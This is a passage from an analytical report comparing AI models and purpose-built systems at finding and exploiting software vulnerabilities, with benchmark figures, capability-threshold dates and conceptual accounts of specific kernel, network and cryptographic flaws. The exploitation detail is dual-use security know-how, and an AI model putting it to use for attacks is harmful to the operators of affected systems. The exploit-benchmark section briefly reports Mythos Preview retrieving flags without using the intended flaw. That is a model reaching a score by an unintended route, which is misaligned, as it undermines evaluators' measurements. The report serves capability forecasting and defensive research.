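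De Moor and Ziegler are unsure why GPT-5 did so well, but they noticed that it wrote long, correct sequences of commands in a single step. These commands gathered information and, depending on the results, went straight on to an attack. Early reasoning models had made XBOW's agents worse because finding a flaw in a website takes a lot of exploration. An agent using DeepSeek's R1 model once thought for many minutes before sending the site a single request, and eventually wrote an elaborate exploit in which every web address was wrong.

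This experiment kept the system fixed and changed the model, so it is good evidence that GPT-5 was better for this work than the pair of models it replaced. It doesn't measure how much XBOW's platform added to GPT-5, even though the post's title credits XBOW with unleashing the model's hidden power. Measuring that would require running GPT-5 on the same tasks with only general tools. If it solved 75% of them that way, the platform would be adding four percentage points, and if it solved 30%, 49 points. Either result would be consistent with everything XBOW published. Subtracting OpenAI's 27% from XBOW's 79% doesn't measure this either, because the two companies used different tasks.

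The companies also chose different baselines. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, whereas XBOW compared it with Sonnet and Gemini. OpenAI's tests very probably missed a real difference between its own two models. Its comparison would have been right if GPT-5 and o3 were equally good and both much better than Sonnet and Gemini, but this is unlikely because De Moor and Ziegler say they "didn't get much joy out of o3", though they publish no score for it. The difference also seems partly general, because writing long command sequences would be useful in any agent loop with a command line.

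Missing that difference doesn't make the High verdict wrong, and de Moor and Ziegler say they don't dispute OpenAI's assessment. OpenAI had warned in the system card that its results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability", because better scaffolds or elicitation could raise them substantially. That warning was correct, but a forecaster can't use it to estimate how far the model's true ability is above the lower bound, and two models with the same lower bound can have very different abilities.

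OpenAI's capture-the-flag tests could register a large improvement. GPT-5 scored 27% on them in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. But in August the tests had not shown the improvement that was already visible on XBOW's platform.

### Nginx flaws without a pipeline

By 2024, models had shown some ability to find vulnerabilities with very little tooling. Ristea and Mavroudis, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, built a test from the AI Cyber Challenge semifinal's version of the web server Nginx. The organisers had published that version after the semifinal, so recently that its planted flaws were unlikely to be in the models' training data.

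For each flaw, the model received the fuzz target's code, the file or files containing the flaw, and the sanitizer error it had to cause. It then wrote an input. Ordinary software ran the input and returned the result, and if the attempt failed, the model criticised it and tried again. The model had up to three rounds, each allowing five attempts. The researchers patched all the other flaws first to keep the model focused on the one they were testing. The model had no debugger, fuzzer or command line.

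In the first version of the study, from 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview succeeded on 64.71% of the flaws. Other models scored between 11.76% and 17.65%. In a later version, which added models from early 2025, o1-preview triggered 13 of 14 flaws, or about 93%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini each triggered 10, and Gemini 1.5 Pro triggered 4.

Some of the models were the same in both versions of the study, so better models can't explain why their scores rose. The early percentages correspond to 11, 2 and 3 successes out of 17, and dropping three flaws accounts for some of the rise. But 3 of 14 is only 21%, and the two releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the later study scored 43% and 50%. One likely cause is that the researchers changed how most models submitted their inputs, after having trouble reading replies in different formats. This can't explain o1-preview's improvement, because that model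 couldn't use the new method.

Some failures were also very close to success. Triggering one flaw required a web address of more than 2,000 characters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the right part of the site and made the address long, but never long enough. A one-line Python script could have produced an address of the right length. The AI Cyber Challenge finalists had their models write scripts for much the same reason, whereas this test required the finished input. o1-preview sometimes refused a task, then solved it on another attempt.

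The results are good evidence that some bare models could produce a proof of vulnerability when given the flaw's location, before Big Sleep or the final had shown what compound systems could do. They are only weak evidence of whether the models could find that location themselves. A contest system had to search all of Nginx without being told that a particular file was faulty. The test also counted a crash as success, so "exploitation" in the paper's title overstates what the test measured.

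### GPT-5 in live contests

A year later, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (*GPT-5 at CTFs*, 2025) entered GPT-5 in three capture-the-flag contests against human teams. The tasks were new, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. They either pasted each task into ChatGPT with a short prompt or used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If an answer from ChatGPT failed, they showed the model the error message.

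| Contest | GPT-5's place | Active teams |
|---|---|---|
| ASIS CTF qualifier | 25th | 368 |
| CorCTF | 49th | 474 |
| snakeCTF qualifier | 43rd | 518 |

At ASIS, one of the year's most highly rated contests, GPT-5 finished between the teams then ranked third and seventh in the world. This is consistent with OpenAI's score of 27%, because a model can solve a minority of hard tasks and still beat most of the field. GPT-5 solved 10 tasks across all three contests, and many of the teams it beat must have solved very few.

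One of the ten involved a service that encrypted messages in three layers. Each layer had a five-character key with about 60 million possible values, so guessing all three keys at once would have taken roughly 7 million years. GPT-5 designed a message that made the first layer produce two identical blocks. Comparing the results cancelled out that layer's effect and left two unknown keys. GPT-5 then listed what every possible key for one of those layers would produce and looked for a match from the other, so the numbers of guesses for the two keys were added instead of multiplied. Once it had those keys, it could search for the first layer's key separately. The attack took minutes on an ordinary computer.

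This was impressive for a model with hardly any scaffold, but the task was cryptography. The other two tasks that Reworr and colleagues analyse in detail involved a faulty signature scheme and the control of a simulated power supply. None of the three resembled finding a memory error in a large program. The times the researchers give for these tasks are for GPT-5 Pro, a more expensive version of the model, and a person passed messages back and forth. They didn't enter o3, so the contests can't confirm that GPT-5 was the better model. The contests do show that a general prompt was enough to bring out strong hacking-related skills.

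### Why a test can miss an ability

Weak elicitation is the easiest problem to recognise, because the same model does better on the same tasks when evaluators change the prompt, tools or answer format. Naptime showed this, and the revised Nginx results suggest it. OpenAI sometimes puts a lot of effort into elicitation. For its downloadable gpt-oss models, it tested versions with extra training meant to imitate misuse, and they only matched o3. But extra training doesn't replace good tools, and these aren't the models inside XBOW or Big Sleep.

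A test can also use the wrong tasks, even if it elicits everything a model can do. Google's code-spotting tests and OpenAI's simulated networks had this problem for anyone interested in finding bugs. More attempts or a better prompt won't fix it, and a forecaster can detect it only by comparing the tasks themselves.

Small budgets cause a different error. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a flaw on each independent attempt. It would succeed about 14% of the time with 15 attempts, but more than 99% of the time with 500, provided that a validator could recognise the success. Evaluators who allowed only 15 attempts would probably report that the model couldn't find the flaw. The full Nginx test of o1-preview cost $105.54, or about $7.50 per flaw, whereas RoboDuck and BugBuster each spent over $900 per flaw, including patching, in the AI Cyber Challenge final. If a compound system succeeds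 where a small evaluation failed, the reason may be the number of attempts rather than the quality of its tools.

Finally, an evaluation may measure the right ability accurately but not flag a model because the developer set the threshold above finding bugs. This is the simplest explanation for how o3 could be rated below High while similar models helped find both planted and previously unknown flaws in the final. It doesn't explain why GPT-5 and o3 scored similarly, since a threshold doesn't affect scores. Forecasters should therefore consider a model's scores separately from whether it reached the threshold.

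## When did models with only general tools reach the same milestones?

Test scores are a poor way to date these milestones because they can miss real progress, as they probably did with GPT-5. The first published flaws that bare models found in real software are more direct evidence. These begin in May 2025, when o3 found one after a researcher gave it a prompt and some code. By 2026, AI companies were running their models on hundreds of projects. People gave the models very different amounts of help, so the dates mean little unless we know how much help each model had.

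### A kernel flaw from a prompt alone

Security researcher Sean Heelan had found a flaw by hand in the login code of ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. When OpenAI released o3, he used that flaw to test it. He gave o3 no scaffold or tools, so it could only read what he sent and write an answer (Heelan, 2025, *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*).

Heelan chose the code that o3 read, about 3,300 lines that included the code that handles one type of request, the functions it calls, and the code that receives and parses requests. He also explained how ksmbd works and told o3 to look for use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. In 100 runs, o3 found the known flaw 8 times, found nothing 66 times, and made 28 false reports. (These add up to 102, so one of the figures is slightly off.) Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the flaw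 in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never found it.

Heelan then sent o3 the code for every type of request, about 12,000 lines. o3 found the known flaw only once in 100 runs, but another of its reports described a flaw that Heelan hadn't known about. In ksmbd, two connections can share one session. If the second connection logs off while a request on the first is using the session's user record, the logoff code waits only for requests on its own connection to finish before it releases the record. The first connection's request then keeps using memory that the kernel may already be using for something else.

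o3 also understood part of the problem better than Heelan had. Some of its reports on the original flaw pointed out that the fix he had proposed would not work, for the same reason.

o3 found a real zero-day without any tools, but Heelan did several jobs that software does in a compound system. He picked a promising part of the kernel, named the type of flaw, and read the reports, of which roughly one in 50 was useful. o3 didn't supply an input that triggered the flaw, so confirming it took someone who knew the code. Choosing the code would probably have been easy to automate, because Heelan used a rule that a program could follow, but his judgement of the reports would have been harder to replace.

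### Unknown flaws from a benchmark

A month later, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released a much larger test, *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), built from 1,507 flaws that OSS-Fuzz had found in 188 projects. The model gets the source code from before the fix, a short description of the flaw, and a copy of the program compiled with sanitizers. It works in an isolated container with a command line, where it can submit inputs and see the results. An input counts only if it crashes the old version and not the fixed one.

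Most of the runs used OpenHands, a general coding agent. Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced 17.9% of the flaws when given their descriptions. GPT-5, also given the descriptions, reproduced 7.7% of a subset of 300 flaws at minimal reasoning effort and 22.0% at high effort. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% with the descriptions and 3.5% without them, so much of the difficulty was in knowing what to look for.

The researchers also ran GPT-4.1 in two general coding agents and in two agents that other teams had designed for capture-the-flag tasks. All four had similar success rates, so the security-specific designs gave no visible advantage here, though they were designed for a different kind of task. The four agents often solved different tasks, and together they solved 18.4%, nearly twice as many as the best one alone.

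Wang and colleagues took 759 inputs that crashed even the fixed versions of the programs and tested them on the latest releases, where 35 still caused a crash. These crashes came from nine previously unknown flaws, which the models had not been asked to find and which had been in the code for an average of at least 969 days.

The team then removed the descriptions and ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 431 projects. GPT-4.1 found 7 unknown flaws and GPT-5 found 22. Both models found 4 of the same flaws, so the total rose to 34. OSS-Fuzz supports all of these projects, so fuzzers had presumably missed these flaws. But GPT-5 found about one flaw for every 20 projects, and the sanitizers and fuzz targets were already in place.

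The paper first appeared in June 2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August, so the GPT-5 results must come from a later version. GPT-4.1's discovery of seven flaws could date from June.

CyberGym has since become a standard test in AI companies' reports. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 920 flaws in 139 projects and also required agents to discover the flaw and write a patch.

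### Claude Opus 4.6 and 500 flaws

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Anthropic's researchers had used the model before its release to find more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source code.

Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, who ran the search at Anthropic, put Claude in a virtual machine with the latest versions of the projects, along with Python and ordinary command-line programs. They also installed debuggers and fuzzers but gave no instructions for using them. They concentrated on memory errors because crashes and sanitizers make those easy to confirm. Claude then removed duplicates and ranked the remaining crashes by importance. Human researchers checked every flaw before reporting it, and Anthropic hired outside researchers when its staff could no longer keep up.

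When Claude Opus 4.6 looked for vulnerabilities in Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files, it first tried fuzzing and then read through the code, but neither worked. It then turned to the project's history, found a commit that had fixed a security problem, and looked for other places that used the same function without the fix. Opus 4.6 used this method, called variant analysis, without being told to. In Big Sleep's 2024 experiment, the researchers had built the method in and selected the commits themselves.

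Another flaw was in CGIF, a library for GIF images, whose code relied on compressed data never being larger than the original. GIF compression builds a table of repeated patterns, and when the table fills up, the compressor inserts an extra code and starts a new table. Claude created an image that filled the table, and the extra codes made the output larger than the memory CGIF had reserved. A fuzzer could run every line of the library without producing such an image.

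Outsiders could check only a little of this at first. A post hosted by the security project Openwall (2026) traced what appeared to be the fixes for the three flaws that Anthropic had described, and noted that the flaws had no numbers in the standard vulnerability catalogue. Better confirmation came from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, and that Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity. That is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws that Mozilla fixed in all of 2025.

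So the general claim looks sound, though readers have to trust Anthropic for the figure of 500. Carlini and colleagues don't report the number of runs, the cost, or how many reports their reviewers rejected, so readers can't judge the model's efficiency.

### Claude Mythos Preview and a ranked list of files

Two months later Anthropic described a larger search with a stronger model. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, give more detail about the procedure:

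1. The researchers start a container with no internet access that holds the program and its source code.
2. Claude rates each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file of fixed values gets 1, and one that parses data from the internet might get 5.
3. Separate copies of Claude Code each concentrate on one file, starting with the highest-rated. The prompt is about a paragraph long and essentially asks for a vulnerability.
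4. Each agent reads code, runs the program, adds debugging output if it wants to, and either gives up or writes a report with a proof.
5. A final agent judges whether the report is real and important.
6. Professional reviewers check the most severe flaws before Anthropic tells the maintainers.

About a thousand runs of this kind on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. A computer receiving data over TCP can acknowledge separate ranges of bytes, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the holes, the ranges still missing. If one acknowledgement removed the only hole and also added a new one, OpenBSD would write through a null pointer and crash. An attacker could cause this by starting the acknowledged range about two billion bytes away. The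 start had to be no higher than the hole and also higher than everything acknowledged so far, which would normally be impossible. But OpenBSD never checked where the range started, and it compared positions by subtracting 32-bit numbers. At that distance both subtractions overflowed, so both comparisons came out true.

The run that found this flaw cost less than $50. As Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the $20,000 is the more useful figure.

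Anthropic also claims to have found thousands more high- and critical-severity flaws, a claim that deserves more caution. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws when the post appeared. Expert contractors had reviewed 198 reports and given 89% of them exactly the same severity rating as the model. But Anthropic sends its most severe findings to reviewers first, so those reports are not a random sample.

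Anthropic's internal test on OSS-Fuzz projects is better evidence of how much the model itself had improved. Each model got one run at each of about 7,000 entry points, and the researchers graded the worst crash it caused from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest grades and one at grade 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the two lowest grades and took complete control of the program in ten cases.

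### From a crash to a working exploit

Until then, bare models had been much worse at writing exploits than at finding flaws. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. When Anthropic reran the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in the file-sharing server of FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote an exploit that gave an attacker full control of the machine without logging in.

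Two academic benchmarks soon made it possible to compare companies' models. ExploitGym contains 898 flaws from OSS-Fuzz projects, Chrome's V8 engine and the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, so it does not have to find the flaw. It has two hours to turn that input into an exploit and retrieve a hidden string. *ExploitGym* (2026) reports 157 successes for Mythos Preview in Claude Code and 120 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Codex. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 for Opus 4.6.

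The best result is therefore about 17% of the tasks, with the standard defences switched off. Success rates fell substantially, though not to zero, when the researchers switched the defences on. Models sometimes retrieved the string without using the intended flaw, which didn't count as a success. Mythos Preview did this in 69 of the 226 tasks where it retrieved the string.

ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8. Mythos Preview achieved the hardest goal, running code of its choice, on 21 of them. Cheng and colleagues report that only one other model on the scoreboard did this, on two flaws, and that it needed a proprietary scaffold.

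GPT-6 Astra later got a perfect score on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI worried that the flaws had been in the model's training data, so it built a newer set of 20 from vulnerabilities disclosed that summer. While working on those, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an exploit. In tests led by experts, it also combined previously unknown flaws to escape a browser's protections and run commands on the computer. OpenAI does not describe which tools Astra had in the expert-led tests or how much the experts guided it, so these tests are weaker evidence about a bare model than the two benchmarks.

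### When developers raised official flags

AI companies also publish their own milestones, as warnings and capability thresholds. The earliest warning came from Google. *Gemini 2.5* explains that Google's safety policy sets an alert well below each critical level, so that if a model stays under the alert, its successor is unlikely to exceed the critical level before the next round of testing. The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that the March release of the model had reached the alert for helping attackers. On 16 April, Google still described its report on dangerous capabilities as coming soon, so the alert probably became public between 16 April and 9 May.

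The March release solved 6 of 8 easy tasks, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones in Google's main test set. Google expected that models might reach the critical level in the foreseeable future, but this hadn't happened by February 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the newer model was again above the alert level and below the critical level.

Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* dates OpenAI's first High designation, for GPT-5.3-Codex, to 5 February 2026, the day Anthropic released Opus 4.6. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, about seven months after its first High one.

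### Lead times

The table compares the first public results of each kind. A general agent with standard tools installed counts as a bare model.

| Milestone | First public compound system | First public bare model | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a known flaw | Capture-the-flag agents in CyberGym, 2025 | General coding agents in CyberGym, 2025 | None in that test |
| Finding a planted flaw | AI Cyber Challenge semifinal, August 2024 | o1-preview on Nginx, late 2024, with the faulty file supplied | At most 4 months |
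| Finding one unknown flaw | Big Sleep, October 2024 | o3, May 2025 | 7 months |
| Finding many unknown flaws | XBOW, June 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 8 months |
| Writing a working exploit for a memory error | No earlier case from Big Sleep, the contest finalists or XBOW | Claude Opus 4.6, twice in several hundred attempts; Claude Mythos Preview, regularly (both reported by April 2026) | None observed |

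Only the third and fourth rows give a usable lead time. CyberGym tested both kinds of agent together, and earlier systems of either kind had probably reproduced known flaws already. In the second row, the contest systems had to search for the flaw, while o1-preview only had to trigger it. The left cell of the last row may be empty because nobody had built such a system or because nobody had published one. XBOW's 2025 exploits were for website flaws, so they don't count here.

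In the third row, Big Sleep's find came in October 2024, and Heelan published o3's seven months later, in May 2025. OpenAI's first High designation came 16 months after Big Sleep's find. These two intervals measure different things, though either could be described as the time that models took to catch up with the system.

The seven-month lag is a difference in performance, between a model with security tools finding an unknown flaw and a model without them doing the same. The 16-month lag ends at an official designation, whose timing depends on where a company sets its threshold, when it runs its tests, and how cautious it is about an unclear result. OpenAI made its designation explicitly as a precaution, almost nine months after its own model o3 had found a kernel flaw. Using the 16-month lag to predict when the next model will match a compound system would give a date that is far too late.

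For Google, which built Big Sleep, the lag depends on which of its own thresholds one counts. Its alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro came about seven months after Big Sleep's find, a little before Heelan's post, but its critical level had still not been reached 16 months after the find. Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro also considers how much the model could cut the cost of attacks "if integrated into an AI system", so even a flag attached to a model can be partly about a system.

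### How far to trust the dates

The lead times depend on which finds count as first. Team Atlanta's system found a simple crash in SQLite in August 2024, and counting it would lengthen the lead for finding one unknown flaw from seven months to nine. If the bare model must also produce a proof of vulnerability, o3's find doesn't count, and CyberGym's unknown flaws, from June 2025 or later, replace it.

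The lead for "many unknown flaws" depends even more on what counts. Google announced 26 vulnerabilities from model-written fuzz targets in November 2024, and counting those would give a lead of 15 months over Opus 4.6. But if GPT-5's 22 flaws in CyberGym are enough for a bare model to qualify, the gap between XBOW and GPT-5 could be as short as two months. These choices are all reasonable, so the table's eight months should carry an error margin of at least half a year in either direction.

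Publication also lags discovery, because maintainers need time to fix a flaw before anyone describes it and companies often hold results until a product launch. If each date in the third row is up to two months late, the true lead could be between five and nine months. Delays in the two dates partly cancel out, so they matter less than the choice of which results count as firsts.

Private work is a bigger problem. A bare model's date records when somebody tried it and published the result, but the model may have been able to do the job earlier, which would make the systems' lead look too long. Heelan's own test suggests such a delay. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out before o3, found his known flaw in 3 of 100 runs, so a patient researcher might have used it to find an unknown one early in 2025. Attackers and intelligence agencies also have strong reasons to keep good systems secret, which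 would make the lead look too short. Outsiders can't tell which error is larger.

The hardest problem is the meaning of "bare". The next table compares Big Sleep in 2024 with the later searches that found unknown flaws.

| Search | Tools supplied | Who chose where to look | Scale | Who checked the finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, 2024 | Code browser, Python, debugger, program built with extra checks | Researchers selected commits | Not published | Software, then people |
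| o3, May 2025 | None | Heelan | 100 runs | Heelan |
| CyberGym's open search, 2025 | Command line, fuzz targets built with sanitizers | The model, within each project | 431 projects | Sanitizers, then people |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Command line, Python, debuggers, fuzzers | Apparently the model | Not published | Sanitizers, the model, then people |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Claude Code, sanitizers, debuggers | The model, through a file-ranking step | About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD | Sanitizers, a final agent, then people |

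Opus 4.6 was at least as well equipped with tools as Big Sleep. But Google's engineers wrote special tools and a search method for their agent, while Anthropic's installed ordinary programs and let the model decide how to search. It therefore seems fair to call Opus 4.6 bare.

It is much harder to say the same of the Mythos Preview search. It used a simple but designed workflow that rated the files, gave each agent its own file and sent the reports to a final agent. RoboDuck also ranked its leads before spending much on them, and nobody hesitated to call it a system. Carlini and colleagues also say they used the same scaffold as in their earlier searches, so the Opus 4.6 search may have included a ranking step that the February post left out.

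If the Mythos Preview search counts as a compound system, the date when a bare model could regularly write exploits moves by only one month, from April to May 2026, when Anthropic published Mythos Preview's ExploitGym results in plain Claude Code. Excluding every search with a sanitizer, debugger or fuzzer supplied in advance would matter more, because it would leave only the single flaw that o3 found. The cell for many unknown flaws would then be empty, and XBOW's lead would have reached 16 months by October 2026 and still be continuing. That rule is probably too strict, since a capable model could install those programs itself in minutes, but a forecaster who wants a lead time has to define what counts as a compound system before looking up the dates.

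## Does the system around the model still matter?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the security company AISLE published a reply within two days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, argued that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model", a moat being an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. AISLE sells a system that finds and patches flaws using models from several companies, while Anthropic sells the model, so each company's account of the results suits its business.

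Fort divides the work into stages, including finding code worth examining, spotting the flaw, checking that it is real and exploiting it. He thinks only some of these need a leading model. He points out that Anthropic's search ranked files, used sanitizers and had a final agent check the reports, which is close to what AISLE does. If he is right, cheap models should recognise the same flaws once a system has directed them to the right code.

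### Small models and isolated code

Fort began with the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview had found and exploited. The faulty function copies a credential from a network message into a 128-byte buffer. A header already fills 32 of those bytes, leaving 96, but the credential can be up to 400 bytes long, so as many as 304 bytes can be written past the end of the buffer. The caption bug described at the start of this report is the same kind of error.

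He gave eight small or cheap models only this function and a description of its role, and asked each to assess the function's security in a single reply without tools. All eight found the overflow. The smallest, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, cost $0.11 per million tokens.

The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Only GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole flaw, including the two comparisons that overflow. Kimi K2 explained part of it, and Qwen3 32B called the code robust. The prompts contained hints, such as advice to consider what happens when numbers wrap around, which is the central difficulty of this flaw.

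The models' ranking changed from task to task. One task used a short Java program that looks vulnerable to SQL injection but is safe because it discards the user's text. GPT-OSS-20b correctly identified it as safe, but the larger GPT-OSS-120b did not. Fort calls such uneven abilities "jagged".

Critics objected that extracting the function in advance removes the search. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured the effect by giving five models the whole file and then only the faulty function, with eight runs each. With the whole FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 named the right function as its main finding in 2 of 8 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned it in 7 runs, but only after reporting something else, and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed it every time. With only the function, all three identified the problem in every run. With the whole OpenBSD file, no model gave a complete explanation.

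So narrowing the code made a large difference. This supports Fort's claim that systems matter but weakens his evidence that small models can do most of the work. Semgrep also has an interest in its conclusion that code-scanning software should pick out suspicious places before a model looks at them, because it sells such software.

A general agent loop may help models find some of the flaws they miss when given whole files. The security company Vidoc ran Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, a general coding agent. Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. In Semgrep's test, Opus 4.6 had missed this flaw in all 8 whole-file runs. The prompts may have differed as well as the tools, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the agent loop. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos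 findings with public models* concludes that defenders should prepare for attackers who already have these abilities.

Another objection came from a reader, Chase Brower, who gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired FreeBSD function and found that it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models on both versions, three times each. They flagged the vulnerable version in all 18 runs and the repaired one in 12 of 18. Most of the false reports were based on the credential's length being negative, which is impossible because the program stores it as an unsigned number.

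A repaired function is unusually hard to judge because it looks almost the same as a vulnerable one. The models would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code, but as with XBOW's suspected flaws, real flaws are so rare that false alarms would far outnumber them even if the false-alarm rate were much lower. Fort accepts this and argues that it is why a system has to check the model's reports. That is a fair reply, but the isolated-code test didn't include such a system.

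The test didn't include a working exploit either. Fort asked the models how they would attack FreeBSD when the instructions needed more than 1,000 bytes and the overflow had room for about 304. Mythos Preview had solved this by spreading the instructions over 15 network requests. None of the small models suggested that. Some proposed shorter attacks that looked plausible, but nobody ran them. Fort himself suggests that Mythos Preview may have a real lead in this kind of engineering.

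### A scan of the whole FreeBSD kernel

AISLE's next experiment put the search back in. Fort, in *System Over Model*, describes nano-analyzer, a deliberately simple scanner of about 1,700 lines of Python. It doesn't decide where to look, because it reads every file separately. For each file, a cheap model does three jobs:

1. It writes a security briefing that covers what the file does, where outside input enters and which buffers have a fixed size.
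2. It looks for flaws, using the briefing and examples of common kinds of flaw.
3. It reviews each suspected flaw over several rounds, searching the rest of the code for evidence, and then makes a final decision.

The model in nano-analyzer can search text but can't run anything, so the system doesn't produce proof of a vulnerability. It is still a compound system in this report's sense, because its designers fixed the workflow and wrote security knowledge into the prompts.

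Fort first tried it on the 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw, before and after the repair. Three of the six models had also been tested on the isolated code. The table shows how many of their answers were correct.

| Model | Function only, vulnerable | Function only, repaired | nano-analyzer, vulnerable | nano-analyzer, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
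| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Total | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

With nano-analyzer, the models had to examine a whole file and missed the flaw more often, but they raised far fewer false alarms about it. Across all six models, nano-analyzer caught the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the repaired file in 1 of 18 runs. However, Fort seems to have counted only reports about this flaw, so a run could pass even if it falsely reported flaws elsewhere in the file.

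GPT-5.4 found the flaw in all 3 runs with nano-analyzer. When Semgrep gave the model the same file and a simple prompt, it partially succeeded in 2 of 8 runs. This suggests that nano-analyzer's briefing and review help, although three runs is a small sample and each company scored the answers its own way.

Fort then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, with OpenAI's smallest current model, GPT-5.4 nano. The scan took 10 hours. Hundreds of suspected flaws remained after the model's own review, and Fort acknowledges that many were wrong. His team sorted them by the scanner's confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants.

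The team reported several flaws to FreeBSD. Fort's post describes two bugs as confirmed, both in the part of the kernel where Mythos Preview found its flaw, but it shows the maintainer, Rick Macklem, confirming only one of them, a fix that had been missing since 2017. The team also found what appears to be a 26-year-old memory error in networking code and sent the FreeBSD security team an input that triggers it. FreeBSD was still investigating that report when Fort published.

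The scan is a fairly good answer to the objection about search, because nobody told the model which file or function to examine and at least one new find was real. But the flaw behind Mythos Preview's famous FreeBSD result was a fairly simple overflow, and Fort doesn't report trying nano-analyzer on the subtler OpenBSD flaw. He also tried it on 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's main system had found. It reliably detected only a handful, and he chose the one it detected most reliably for his published comparison.

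The false-alarm problem is only partly solved. Fort gives no false-positive rate for the kernel scan, and the coding assistants that helped judge the best candidates may have used much stronger models than GPT-5.4 nano. The model calls for both scans and the benchmark tests cost under $100 in total, but experts also had to spend time checking the results. The objection about writing exploits still stands because the experiment did not include that step.

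### New models on an unchanged platform

AISLE changed both the model and the system, so its results can't separate their effects. XBOW's comparisons change only the model. Its benchmark consists of vulnerable versions of open-source web applications, with flaws that people had already found. A model gets 80 actions, each a command or a script, and succeeds only if XBOW's platform can validate an attack.

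XBOW's *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models also had the source code. *GPT-5.5 and XBOW* (Ford, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 missed 44% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 and 75% fewer than GPT-5. GPT-5.5 did better without the source code than GPT-5 did with it.

So replacing the model removed three-quarters of the misses in about ten months, on top of the gain XBOW had seen when it adopted GPT-5. These are XBOW's own figures, and neither post states how many flaws the benchmark contains. But the figures suggest that much of the improvement in compound systems since 2025 came from their models.

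A fixed platform doesn't suit every model equally well. When XBOW (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, the model "looked weak" at first, apparently because the budget counted actions and the model used it up by working in smaller steps. Ziegler left Opus 4.7 out of the comparison for a related reason. Which model seems best also depends on whether the budget is set in tokens or money. Mythos Preview needed the fewest tokens to find a flaw, but it was so expensive that a cheaper model given more time could often do better for the same money.

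Ziegler also removed parts of the set-up. Every flaw in the benchmark is visible in the source code, yet removing access to the running website reduced the models' performance more than removing the code did. Mythos Preview lost less than the others, probably because it reads code well. This is good evidence that testing ideas on running software helps, but it doesn't support XBOW's particular design, because a model with an ordinary command line can also send requests to a website.

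Ziegler's colleagues also used Mythos Preview in Claude Code, but the post includes no benchmark score for that setup. XBOW's GPT-5 experiment left open how much the platform adds to a given model, and without such a score the question remains open for websites.

### One model in three set-ups

*CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) directly compares its authors' own system on source code with Atlantis, the winner of the AI Cyber Challenge, and Claude Code, a general coding agent. All three ran on the same models, first Claude Sonnet 4.6 and then DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights anyone can download. Each run was limited to four hours, $100 in model fees and 12 processor cores.

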